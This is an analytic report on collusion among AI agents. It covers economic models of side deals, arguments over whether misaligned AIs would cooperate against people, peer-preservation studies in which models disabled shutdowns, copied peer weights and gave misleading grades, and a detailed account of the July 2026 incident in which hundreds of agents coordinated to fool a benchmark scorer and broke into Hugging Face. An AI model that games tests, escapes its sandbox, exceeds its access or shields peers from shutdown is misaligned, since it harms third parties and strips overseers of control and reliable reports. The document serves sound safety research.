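Suppose an employer pays each of two workers half of what he produces, and luck is equally likely to add $100 to a worker's output or take $100 away. Luck then raises or lowers each worker's pay by $50. If the two workers' luck is unrelated, the employer can reduce this risk by paying each a quarter of his own output and a quarter of the other's. Half the time, one worker's good luck cancels the other's bad luck. The variance of each worker's pay, the usual measure of such risk, falls by half.

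A worker who produces another dollar's worth of output now gets 25 cents instead of 50, so he has less reason to work. But the two workers together still get 50 cents of that dollar. If they can watch each other and agree to work hard, they will choose the same effort as before, and the employer can pay them less for taking risks. Neither worker cares about her profits, but their cooperation helps her because she has given them a common interest in producing more.

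Itoh (1990) found the same benefit in a more general model in *Coalitions, incentives, and risk sharing*. In the 1993 version, he proves that side deals can let the employer obtain any combination of efforts at a lower cost than without them. The benefit extends to jobs where she can observe only the workers' combined output, provided the workers are similar enough.

A side deal between workers helps the employer only if the workers can see something she can't. If they see only the same output figures she does, the deal can't depend on how hard each of them worked. They can still use it to insure each other against low pay, but this weakens the bonuses she designed to make them work, and she could have offered the same insurance herself if it had been worth it. Varian likewise finds that mutual insurance hurts the employer when it covers events she can also observe. It helps her when it covers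 risks that only the workers can see, because they then bear less risk and she can pay them less.

#### When comparing workers is better

The employer can also reduce risk by comparing the workers. Two salespeople in the same town may both do well when the local economy is strong. If she pays each partly for doing better than the other, the economy has less effect on their pay. But if the salespeople can make side deals, they can both slow down and still look equally good. The employer therefore has to choose between benefiting from their cooperation and benefiting from the comparison.

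As Itoh explains, Holmström and Milgrom prove that side deals help the employer only if the correlation between the workers' luck is below a certain level. A correlation of 0 means their luck is unrelated, and 1 means they always have good or bad luck together. In the model, if two identical workers have a cost of effort that rises with the square of the effort, basing pay on a comparison of the two leaves 1 − ρ² of the original variance in each worker's pay, where ρ is the correlation. Sharing the bonuses and allowing side deals leaves (1 + ρ)/2.

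| Correlation between the workers' luck | Variance left by comparing workers, without side deals | Variance left by sharing bonuses, with side deals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 94% | 62.5% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 75% |
| 0.9 | 19% | 95% |
| 1 | 0% | 100% |

In this version, side deals help the employer if the correlation is below 0.5 and hurt her if it is above. With a correlation of 1, comparison removes the risk completely, and side deals would take that advantage away from her.

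Comparing workers can lead them to sabotage each other. In 1989, Edward Lazear analysed this problem among workers who compete for a prize. An employer can discourage sabotage by reducing the difference in pay or by keeping the rivals apart. Itoh gives the example of sending two candidates for promotion to offices in California and Massachusetts. If the employer can't prevent sabotage, she may prefer to make the workers jointly responsible, even when a fairly high correlation would otherwise favour comparison. These workers resemble the agents in the first game, who damage what people value while trying to take control from each other.

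#### How far the results apply to AI agents

The harmful effects of side deals may carry over to AI agents more easily than the benefits. Copies of the same model are likely to find the same tasks difficult and make many of the same mistakes, so their results may be highly correlated. Comparing workers helps an employer most when their results are correlated, so that is also when she loses most if they collude. In Holmström and Milgrom's model, side deals helped the employer because they let workers who dislike risk share it, which reduced what she had to pay them for taking it. She would not save money this way with an AI agent that doesn't mind an unpredictable reward.

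People who use AI agents may also have alternatives to side deals that an employer lacks. Itoh notes that workers who see each other's effort, and who don't make side deals, could report it to the employer, who could then in theory design contracts that give her the best possible result. He rules this out because it is hard to specify in a contract exactly what counts as effort. But people can ask AI agents to report on one another in ordinary language, and can often check the reports against a record of what the agents did. If honest reporting is possible, people may lose more from side deals than Itoh's comparison suggests, because agents that cooperate could also agree on what to report.

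All these models of side deals assume that the workers keep their promises to each other, even when no court would enforce them. Itoh calls this assumption extreme, but he considers it equally extreme to assume that people always break such promises. AI agents could be at either extreme, depending on whether they can verify each other's commitments.

*Contracting with Third Parties*, by Baliga and Sjöström, shows that when outside judges can enforce agreements, the whole group, including the employer, can achieve the best possible result even if some members can make side contracts. The result requires that everyone have access to equally good judges. This condition would fail if AI agents could verify each other's code but people could not.

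## Whether misaligned AI systems would share goals

Misaligned agents can do more harm together than separately only if their goals are compatible. Some writers on AI safety expect that most misaligned agents will have incompatible goals, and that people could stay in control by setting them against one another.

### Why misaligned systems might be rivals

An AI's goals can go wrong in many ways. If two systems go wrong independently, they will probably end up with different goals, so each is likely to be misaligned with the other as well as with people. If one supervises the other and catches it cheating, the supervisor has no loyalty to the cheat, and people can offer a reward for reporting it. People also decide where and how the systems run, so they can set up many such situations before the systems can organise anything themselves.

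A commenter on an AI safety forum argued that some attempts at alignment will probably succeed in part, producing systems that share some concern for people. If one such system wants to preserve people but remove their pleasure, and another wants to preserve them and increase it, they can agree to preserve people and leave their pleasure as it is. The remaining systems would have only an opponent in common. The commenter compared the two groups to the Allies and the Axis in the Second World War, and expected the second group to break up even if it won. Another reader doubted the comparison, because the Soviet Union contributed much to the Allied victory and because democracies still work with autocracies when they have something to gain.

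The commenter also argued that two AIs that each want to remake the universe are in a zero-sum game, where one can gain only what the other loses. But a game is zero-sum only if the AIs' goals are exact opposites, and goals that merely differ lead to a different result. The table gives the first AI's payoff in each case.

| Outcome | The AIs' goals are different | The AIs' goals are opposite |
|---|---|---|
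| The first AI controls everything | 1 | 1 |
| The second AI controls everything | 0 | −1 |
| People shut both AIs down | 0 | 0 |
| The AIs defeat people and toss a coin for control | 0.5 | 0 |

If two AIs have different goals, each would rather toss the coin than let people shut both down. They gain from working together unless their goals are opposite. Developers could try to create opposite goals, but Yudkowsky doubted that anyone can control the goals of neural networks precisely enough.

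People could also offer one of the AIs a deal to expose its partner. Suppose an alliance of two AIs against people has an 80% chance of success, and the AIs would split the proceeds equally. If an AI values control in proportion to how much it has, the alliance is worth as much to it as a guaranteed 40% of everything, so people would have to offer it more than that. If the alliance has only a 10% chance of success, an offer of just over 5% is enough. People can therefore outbid the alliance with a small share while the AIs are weak, provided the AI believes that people will keep their promise.

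### Deals between systems with different goals

Different goals can even make a deal easier to reach. If one AI wants land and another wants computing power, each can get nearly everything it wants, whereas two AIs that want the same land have to divide it.

Some people think that very capable AIs could coordinate without communicating. There may be only a few best ways to reason, and AIs would come to use similar ones as they improved. Each could then predict the other's decision by working out its own, much as two suspects who know each other well might invent the same alibi in separate rooms. This would take abilities far beyond those of present systems, although copies of one model might manage it sooner.

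A more ordinary reason to expect deals is that AIs may be able to negotiate much faster with each other than with people. People would be like a leader who plays two industrial powers off against each other. The powers may hate each other more than they hate the leader's people, but they also meet each other more often, and each meeting gives them another chance to agree on something they both prefer to the leader's offer.

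A critic of this comparison replied that colonial powers often fought each other, and that it mattered which one a people sided with. The Cherokee, for example, fared much better than the Susquehannock or the Pequot. The critic did not claim that colonised peoples generally ended up better off. Rivalry between stronger parties may therefore reduce a weaker party's losses without giving it control.

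### Drexler's conditions for collusion

In 2022, Eric Drexler objected to the common assumption that superintelligent systems would inevitably collude. He accepts that some groups of systems would, but argues that people can choose arrangements in which collusion fails. An example of an arrangement in which it succeeds therefore does not refute his claim. He lists six conditions that affect whether collusion succeeds.

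| Collusion is easier if | Collusion is harder if |
|---|---|
| Few agents have to take part | Many agents have to take part |
| It can succeed without some of them | A single refusal ruins it |
| The agents have similar histories and goals | The agents have different histories and conflicting goals |
| They can communicate freely | They can communicate only through a few channels |
| They meet repeatedly and see what the others do | Each makes a single decision and sees little of the others |
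| They all know that these conditions hold | They lack this knowledge |

Only one of the six points in Drexler's case concerns goals. Systems with compatible goals may still be unable to collude, so his case holds even if misaligned systems turn out to have a lot in common.

The first two conditions interact. One reader pointed out that dictators keep their inner circles small because a rebel in a large circle can more easily find enough allies for a coup. Suppose each agent has an independent 10% chance of being willing to join a plot that needs three members. The chance that at least three are willing is about 0.9% among five agents and about 89% among 50. Adding agents therefore helps the plotters if they need only a few members, but it protects people if the plot needs every agent to stay silent.

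Yudkowsky replied to Drexler that it is hubris to think people can stop much smarter entities from cooperating. Drexler answered that nobody should dismiss a promising approach without something like a theorem. Yudkowsky could believe that weaker systems would fail to cooperate, but he asked how they would stop stronger ones from destroying the world soon afterwards. Drexler thought the weaker systems could help people build strong defences first. Another participant thought two superintelligences in an unrestricted contest would almost certainly collude, but found it plausible that a large, carefully designed group would not.

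Drexler's opponents have a stronger objection when the AI systems are copies of one model, which may have no reason to betray one another. Drexler agreed that copies need careful handling, and that for some purposes people should treat them as a single source of information. In the earlier example of 20 agents, each with a 10% chance of reporting a theft, independent decisions left a 12% chance that all would stay silent. If the 20 agents are five copies each of four models, and copies always decide alike, that chance rises to about 66%.

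### What models have in common

Copies of a model come from the same training, but they do not necessarily share goals. If two copies both want a piece of software to pass its tests, they want the same outcome, but if each wants its own rating to be the highest, they are rivals, even though the same words describe both copies' goals. The agents in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face all came from one developer, and they did cooperate.

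The same distinction applies to models from different developers. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) measured whether models play down controversies about their developers. Three of xAI's Grok models and DeepSeek V3.2 showed the strongest bias, while Meta's Llama 4 Maverick showed no clear bias. Grok and DeepSeek may have acquired the same kind of fault, but it gives them opposite aims when their developers' interests conflict.

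*Utility Engineering* (2025) estimated how strongly models prefer some outcomes to others and compared every pair of models. Larger models had more similar preferences. The paper suggests that this is because developers train them on much the same data. If so, their goals could also have similar errors, in which case the systems would not go wrong independently. But models that had all learned what people want would also have similar preferences, so the similarity alone does not show that they share anything harmful.

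These preferences may not be very stable either. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that models rank countries differently depending on their deployment setting. It then collected 122,500 choices from each model in five settings to test whether the broader values that *Utility Engineering* measured also change. Two models that agree in a questionnaire may disagree when one works as a purchasing agent and the other as a tutor.

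Experiments with games give mixed evidence about how models treat one another. In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026), 23 models played four games in all possible pairs, and pairs that encode information in similar ways cooperated more. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers. Anthropic's models cooperated in 69% to 72% of their choices in the Prisoner's Dilemma, while the rate for Google's ranged from 8% to 57%, so models from the same developer do not always behave alike. Because the experimenters set the payoffs in both studies, the results show how readily models cooperate but provide little evidence about their goals.

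Models may also side with other AIs simply because they are AIs. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, gave 12 models questions with one correct answer and showed them seven other participants who all gave the same wrong one. When the participants were unlabeled, the models switched to the wrong answer 13.3% of the time. This rose to 17.4% when the participants were labeled as fellow AIs. When they were labeled as humans, the rate was 11.8%, not clearly different from the unlabeled rate.

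But meaningless labels had similar effects. When the researchers told a model that it belonged to Group Blue, it followed a blue majority 16.4% of the time and a green majority only 4.2% of the time. The models seem to have a habit of siding with whatever group they are in, and people could use it to divide them as well as unite them. The habit is also easy to weaken. When Soffer and colleagues asked the models to reason before answering, the average effect of group membership was no longer statistically significant.

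### The peer-preservation study

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether models act on a goal that nobody gave them. It examined whether one AI would protect another from being shut down, against its instructions. All eight models sometimes did: Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Z.ai's GLM 4.7, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.1.

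Press reports from April 2026 mention only seven models because the first version of the study did not include Claude Opus 4.5. AlgeriaTech's *The Experiment That Shook AI Safety* says the journal *Science* published the study on 2 April, which seems to be a mistake. The researchers posted it online that week as a working paper, and it later appeared at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

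#### What the models had to do

Each model worked for a fictional company and had a task that affected another AI, its "peer". In some of the six scenarios, the model graded the peer's work, which was bad enough that an honest grade would lead to the peer being shut down. In one of these, the model could also change the setting that controlled the shutdown. In other scenarios, the model managed files on a server that was about to close, and following its instructions meant losing the peer's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

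Nobody told the model to protect the peer. A company file, a memory summary or the model's initial instructions described their past work together. This record included a trust score for the peer, which was 9.5 out of 10 if they had worked well together, 5.2 if the relationship was mixed and 2.1 if the peer had been uncooperative.

The researchers counted four kinds of misbehaviour: giving misleading assessments, disabling the shutdown, obeying only when apparently monitored, and copying the peer's weights to another server.

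#### What they did

The rates at which models protected their peers varied widely. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a trusted peer in 99.7% of trials. Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights in up to 97% of trials and was the only model singled out for all four kinds of misbehaviour. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to refuse openly, calling the shutdown unethical, asking for an appeals process and sometimes trying to change the user's mind. An open refusal still obstructs the user, but people know what has happened.

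When the record described the peer as uncooperative, the models protected it less, but they all still protected it to some degree. This makes it less likely that they were only returning favours. The relationship still mattered, as it does in other experiments. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) found that models playing a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma cooperate more with partners who have a good reputation.

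The presence of a peer also made most models more protective of themselves. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown in 31% of trials on average when it knew of a peer, and in 1% when it did not. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* found the same effect in a separate experiment with four models. Mentioning a peer raised the rate of self-preservation from 1% to 43% in GPT-4o and from 2% to 83% in Gemini 3 Flash. But Yang reports that the models fell into three groups, one of which complied fully, so the behaviour is not universal.

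Potter and colleagues tried to rule out their instructions as the cause of the result. Researchers at Google DeepMind had found that models rarely schemed to save themselves unless the prompt stressed how important it was to achieve their goal. Dawn Song, who led the peer-preservation study, told Kahn that her team's prompts contained no such language. Her team also ran the file scenarios in two software tools that companies use to build agents. Gemini 3.1 Pro frequently copied the weights there too, although the scenarios were still invented.

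#### The replication

*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication by outside researchers, repeated the main tests on five of the models. It found the same pattern in most scenarios, with more protection for peers that had a better record. Its samples were too small to confirm the size of the effect. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original ones, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original team also got results different from its published ones when it reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same set-up. The 99.7% figure may therefore describe a version of the model that no longer exists.

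The replication's most informative test replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across the four models tested, the human and the AI received about the same protection.

Other results suggest that the behaviour does not simply increase with ability. In the Qwen3.5 family, smaller models generally showed more of it than larger ones. More reasoning increased it in Gemini 3 Flash and reduced it in GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5. In OLMo-3-7B, a small model, the combined rate stayed between about 15 and 18 across three stages of training, but the model copied weights less often and more often obeyed only when it seemed to be monitored.

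### Why a model might protect another AI

Language models learn from human writing, in which people often protect their colleagues. John Dickerson of Mozilla.ai, quoted in Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026), gave this as the reason the results did not surprise him. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) supports the idea with evidence about loyalty to people. It found that eight leading models skew their business advice towards the interests of the person they report to, at the expense of the organisation. They did this more for a chief executive than for a board or an external auditor. If models learn office loyalties from human writing, they could apply them to an AI colleague without caring about AIs in particular.

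Models may also have learned too broad a rule against causing harm. Developers train them not to hurt people, and a model might treat shutting down an AI as a similar harm. This would fit Claude Haiku 4.5's open objections and the equal treatment of humans and AIs. *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes Potter and colleagues, who think the cause could be a general aversion to harming other agents or "perhaps something resembling AI solidarity". The replication makes solidarity less likely, since a model that sided with other AIs should have protected the AI more than the employee.

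A third possibility is that the models were playing a role. A trusted colleague, a harsh threshold and an unguarded server are familiar story elements, and a model may continue the story as fiction usually would. Some critics also say the models might have recognised the situation as a test. In the replication, Kimi K2.5's written reasoning acknowledged the conflict with its instructions and gave a justification in 99% of the cases where it misbehaved. This is some evidence against simple confusion, but a model playing a role could write the same thing. Recognising a test could also make a model behave better. The replication suggests this as one reason larger Qwen models, which may be better at spotting tests, misbehaved less.

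Peter Wallich of the Constellation Institute thinks describing the behaviour as protection treats the models too much like people, and that they are "just doing weird things". Yujin Potter replied that the study never claimed the models had a real motive to preserve their peers, and that its name for the behaviour describes only the outcome. Song says her team does not know what causes the behaviour.

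### Whether protecting a peer shows a shared goal

If a goal is a ranking that an agent's choices follow, the study provides some evidence of a goal that nobody assigned. In many trials, models chose the peer's survival over doing their job, and this happened with eight models from six developers. Whether the preference came from imitation, a rule about harm or something else doesn't matter here, provided it lasts. A preference that appears only in certain stories would be much less dangerous than one that appears wherever an AI is at risk.

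The evidence for a goal that could unite AIs against people is weaker. The scenarios tested what one model would do for another, so they contained no agreement or joint plan. A model that also protects human employees may be just as unwilling to help an AI hurt someone. A scenario in which saving the peer clearly harmed a person could distinguish a general aversion to harm from solidarity with AIs, because only the aversion should make the model hesitate. Potter and colleagues have begun to study choices between an AI peer and a human partner, which bear more directly on this question.

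Even so, the results weaken the hope of setting AIs against one another, which depended on a misaligned supervisor having no reason to cover for the system it watches. Some current models do so without bribes or negotiation, even when the two have worked badly together before. Song compares a monitor that protects its peer to a failure of the whole system of oversight. This kind of failure can happen if the monitor is merely reluctant to see another agent shut down. A joint attempt to take money or power would require the agents to have further goals, and protecting a peer is little evidence that they do.

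## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by cooperating agents

In the peer-preservation study, one model at a time chose whether to help another in an invented scenario. In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents worked together on something nobody had asked them to do and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The incident tests the claim that cooperation harms people when agents pursue goals that people do not share.

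Most of what outsiders know about the agents' behaviour comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of the three work for METR and the other for Redwood Research, which both study the risks of AI. OpenAI published its own technical report the same day, calling the incident the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking anyone without authorisation.

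### How isolated agents found one another

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can attack software. Each had to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, using one specified flaw in a target program. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to see the models' full ability. It intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment.

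Many of the tasks were impossible because the specified flaw gave no way to reach the flag. The test's designers estimate that about 30% to 40% of the target programs have this problem. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) have never been solved by any model. Those 198 make up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

The sandboxes shared a service for downloading software. On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible noticed traces of other agents there and left a message asking for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using the service as a message board. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly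 available.

Any agent that saw the first message could have reported the one that wrote it, but none of them did.

### From a test to an attack

At first, the agents mostly helped one another look for valid solutions. Within hours they also worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without attacking the target. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that a scorer would examine the record of their work and fail any agent that hadn't used the specified flaw. By 10 July, most of their messages were about ways to fool this scorer.

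The attack grew out of that project. Some agents thought Hugging Face might hold records that would show how the scorer worked. On 10 July, one of them found login details that had leaked online, and early the next morning it found a weakness in Hugging Face's systems. Hundreds of agents stopped their other work to join in. Of the 533 that had already been using the board for some hours and were still active, over 90% took part. They ran their own commands on Hugging Face's production systems and, according to OpenAI, downloaded four private code repositories.

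Early on 12 July, many of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all 11 that the investigators identified as the attack's main coordinators. The investigators don't know why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own agents until 20 July.

The agents were wrong about the scorer. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI never ran the check that the agents feared, so they could have had perfect scores by submitting the flags they already had. Their cooperation produced its main benefit in the first few hours. Everything afterwards was an attempt to get past a check that did not exist, and the harm it did to Hugging Face shows that agents that cooperate well can do damage even when their plan makes no sense.

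### How much the investigators could see

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts, which included the models' written reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the message board, most of them fragments of files. They estimate that the transcripts cover a little over 90% of what the agents did on the board. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000.

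OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators say that nothing OpenAI removed was important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. They also acknowledge that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some decisions about drafting and redaction.

A more unusual problem is that most of the analysis was done by AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Many transcripts were too long for people to have read them all in the time available. The AI analysts made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time. The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about, which may have made those agents look better-intentioned or better organised than they were. The investigators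 did not catch the model lying, but they are not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

Simple text searches identified most of the messages and the agents that used the board, but the figure of 700 attackers and the accounts of their motives rely on GPT-5.6 Sol's reading of the transcripts. Nobody could question the internal model about these findings because OpenAI had blocked access to it.

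### How the agents organised themselves

About ten hours after the board began, a second agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger budget. The founder passed on its notes, and the second agent became the main coordinator of the project to fool the scorer. It sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. The agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work to others. Of 30 agents that the investigators chose at random, nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator. Other agents took charge of the attack on Hugging Face and divided it into specialised jobs.

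The agents also developed rules for sharing resources. An agent could post HOLD to ask others to wait or VETO to block a plan, and some shared files had an owner who was the only one allowed to change them. Once, a shared file disappeared and its owner did not respond. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to break the rule. It checked how the group had handled a similar case, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked it.

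After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, several began signing their messages cryptographically so others could check who sent them. At least 19 agents had adopted this practice by the end of 13 July, but the agents had managed without signatures for most of the week. They relied on ordinary messages and a few shared habits. They did not read each other's code or merge their goals, which is how some writers expect AIs to cooperate.

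Their coordination was far from perfect. One agent proposed a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none did. Another found that somebody had changed a shared file despite its HOLD. Agents duplicated one another's work, and they raised false alarms and had to apologise for them. Several made confident but wrong predictions about when their computing environments would next restart.

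### Agents that risked their own tasks

Some of the group's experiments were likely to make the agent running them fail its own task. The coordinator assigned recruiters to find volunteers, mostly agents with little of their budget left.

Many volunteers thought they had little to lose. The agents believed the scorer would disqualify any agent that had already seen the correct flag, and some of them had seen it. One such agent still had a very large budget and was reluctant to give it up, but it eventually agreed, reasoning that its own utility was "maybe already near zero". Another agent promised to run an experiment and then tried to delay it by two hours. A recruiter urged it to keep its word because the result would help hundreds of others, and it seems to have gone ahead.

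An agent that cared only about its own score would not accept even a small risk to help the others. Suppose an experiment lowers the volunteer's chance of passing by five percentage points and raises the chances of 300 other agents by one point each. On average, the volunteer loses 0.05 of a pass and the others gain 3 passes in total, so an agent that wants as many agents as possible to pass will volunteer.

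No principal had asked the agents to care about this total. OpenAI gave each agent its own task and intended it to work alone. Getting every agent past the scorer was therefore a shared goal that no one had assigned, though it grew out of the tasks OpenAI had assigned.

The agents did not always put the group first. The agent that first proposed a way to gather information about the scorer cancelled its own experiment minutes before submitting its work, because it decided that the risk to its task outweighed what the others would learn.

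This willingness to help the group differs from peer preservation, since recruiters pressed other agents to end their own runs. One volunteer was allowed to proceed only if it would accept "permadeath".

### What cooperation added

Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with much more time. The clearest example is learning how the scorer worked. Submitting a task ended an agent's run, so a lone agent could never see what happened next. In a group, one member could submit its work and arrange for the others to learn the result.

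The investigators could not say how hard each of the other milestones was, or how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. By 13 July, the agents still had not found a general way to fool the scorer.

The two reports also give different impressions of how much the break-in depended on cooperation. OpenAI attributes the main chain of intrusions to one instance of its internal model. Wijk and colleagues describe several agents building on one another's work. One found the login details and the first weakness, another confirmed the weakness, and a third later ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. In both accounts, hundreds of agents then reused and extended these discoveries.

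A single agent could have caused some of the harm alone. In May, during training, one agent had used a leaked Hugging Face login to search for a missing file. Cooperation seems to have greatly increased the scale of this sort of misconduct, but nobody has rerun the test with agents that could not communicate, so the size of the increase is unknown.

### Why the agents joined the attack

The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol examine the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and classify their reasons for joining. An agent could have more than one reason. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully.

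| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts at the tasks | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents or the group | 21 |

About 60 of the agents were mainly trying to learn about the scorer, and about 30 were mainly trying to find solutions or other agents' records. OpenAI puts more emphasis on solutions, saying that the agents were trying to cheat by finding them online, but in both accounts the agents' goal was a passing score.

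Only 21 agents cited helping others as a reason for joining, but the inclination to help was more widespread. Throughout the week, agents shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks. The investigators found only a few explicit trades and did not notice agents using others' work without contributing anything themselves.

In the transcripts that the investigators checked for this, agents often acknowledged that the attack was not part of their assignment, and none concluded that OpenAI had intended it. One agent noted that attacking outside systems was out of scope, then reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

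### Hesitation, refusal and silence

One agent saw that another was probably using a Hugging Face account to upload harmful files, called this malicious, and refused to take part. A second agent found that it could restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. It chose not to because of the ethical risk, but it kept using its stolen access for other things.

A third agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to request access, but it wondered whether this would be manipulative and asked the board for consent. Another agent vetoed the email as an attempt to manipulate a real person, and the third agent obeyed. The vetoing agent was itself taking part in the break-in, and it appears to be the one that had found the Hugging Face login details, since it used the same name.

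The VETO rule helped the agents organise their cheating, but it also stopped one of them from doing something worse. Such cases were rare, and ethical concerns seldom changed what the agents did.

None of the agents warned a person. GPT-5.6 Sol searched the transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered doing so. Some thought it was not their job, and some saw no easy way to do it. Others raised their concerns on the message board instead, treating the group as the authority.

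If 1,200 agents each had an independent 1% chance of alerting someone, the chance that none would do so would be about six in a million. Even at 0.25% each, there would be about a 95% chance that at least one alerted someone. Either the agents were extremely unlikely to report one another, or their decisions were not independent. Both are plausible, because nearly all of them ran on the same model and could see that others were taking part. This fits Drexler's point that people should sometimes treat copies of one model as a single source of information.

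Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs that the agents tried to deceive humans, though the agents often reasoned about fooling the scorer and getting past automated security checks. In one of the clearest cases of deceiving humans, an agent gave a harmful change to Hugging Face's code an innocent-sounding description.

This makes the incident look less like a conspiracy against people, though the agents may not have been thinking about people. They also had little need to hide. OpenAI says its staff traced suspicious activity on 27 June to agents using an earlier message board, and that on-call staff advised there was no need to stop the test. The agents clearly colluded in the broad sense, but their cooperation is hard to classify under definitions that require secrecy.

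### Whether the agents had goals of their own

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". This description doesn't specify what the agents were trying to achieve. They might have been seeking something for themselves, such as power, or they might have been pursuing a passing score by any available means.

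Some evidence suggests that the agents wanted power. Two-thirds of those in the sample were interested in gaining infrastructure or login details, and by 19 July agents had taken control of parts of OpenAI's systems. But such access is useful for almost any goal, including passing a test, and the agents kept returning to the scorer in their reasoning. Their interest in Hugging Face also faded, partly because they had found nothing there that would help them fool the scorer.

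After the incident, OpenAI tested how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym when it runs with the software and instructions used in OpenAI's public products. In preliminary experiments, this setup could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. If the behaviour came from a strong and lasting desire for power, different instructions would probably not have reduced it so much. However, OpenAI was testing its own product, and a model that wanted power might also behave better in some settings than in others.

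The pursuit of scores fits the evidence better. OpenAI found that cheating had increased during the training that led to the internal model. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it gained access to the original and copied it, and training rewarded the result. But if each agent had cared only about its own score, it would have had no reason to take risks for the others, and more agents would probably have let others do the work.

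The agents may have helped because they were trained to work in teams. OpenAI trained the internal model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. It also trains its leading models to share work through an official communication tool. When this tool was unavailable during training, some agents learned to leave messages for one another elsewhere, and training reinforced the habit. In one training run, the more serious kind of unauthorised communication, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply, although unauthorised communication overall did not become much more common.

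On 6 July, OpenAI replaced the shared service and erased the message board that agents had been using there. The tests restarted the next day, and by 8 July the agents had built a new board. One researcher suggested to the investigators that training in collaboration could explain why agents treated requests from strangers on the board almost as instructions. The investigators could not pursue this because their agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose. They also mention reports of similar message boards among other companies' agents, which suggests that the cause may not be specific to OpenAI's methods.

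The most likely account combines the last two explanations, with the agents' aim coming from the test and their readiness to pursue it for one another's benefit coming at least partly from training. The large share of agents on the internal model is consistent with this, but it doesn't prove that the model was especially inclined to join. Judging that would require knowing how many agents ran on each model.

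If this account is right, misaligned agents can develop a common interest without having a hidden ambition beforehand. OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents the same kind of test, and many of them got a task they could not complete. That was enough to give them a common interest in cheating, and about 700 agents acted on it together by attacking Hugging Face.

It is much harder to say how often this will happen. OpenAI says the incident resulted from a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their work. However, companies are likely to give agents other tasks that turn out to be impossible, and they want agents to be persistent and work together. The investigators' agreement also excluded the question of whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. An experiment could address part of this by having agents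 ask one another for help with something harmful that would not improve anyone's score. Agents that only pursue high scores should have no reason to help, but agents that generally help their peers might do so anyway.

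## Whether AI systems can learn to cooperate only where people want it

OpenAI trained the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack to work with other agents, which may partly explain why the agents helped one another so readily. Developers have good reasons to train teamwork, since some projects are too large for a single agent. But this training would add to the danger if a model that learns to cooperate on approved work also becomes more willing to cooperate on work that nobody approved.

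### Why wanted and unwanted cooperation look alike

According to an argument posted on an AI safety forum after the attack, training AI agents to cooperate where people want it also teaches them to collude. On this view, "collusion" is just people's name for cooperation they dislike. Agents that build software together learn to share what they find, divide up the work and put the team's result ahead of their own. Agents that want to cheat on a test together need the same habits. Because the two situations have the same structure, training can hardly instil these habits in one and not in the other.

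Cooperation that people want can resemble cooperation they don't want. Suppose an AI monitoring another AI catches it attacking a data centre. The monitor can cooperate with a human by reporting the attack, so that the human can shut the attacker down, or with the attacker by staying silent. Either way, two parties cooperate at the expense of a third. Agreements between companies can be just as ambiguous. Firms that agree to keep prices high and AI developers that agree to slow down a dangerous race both limit competition, and antitrust law may be suspicious of both.

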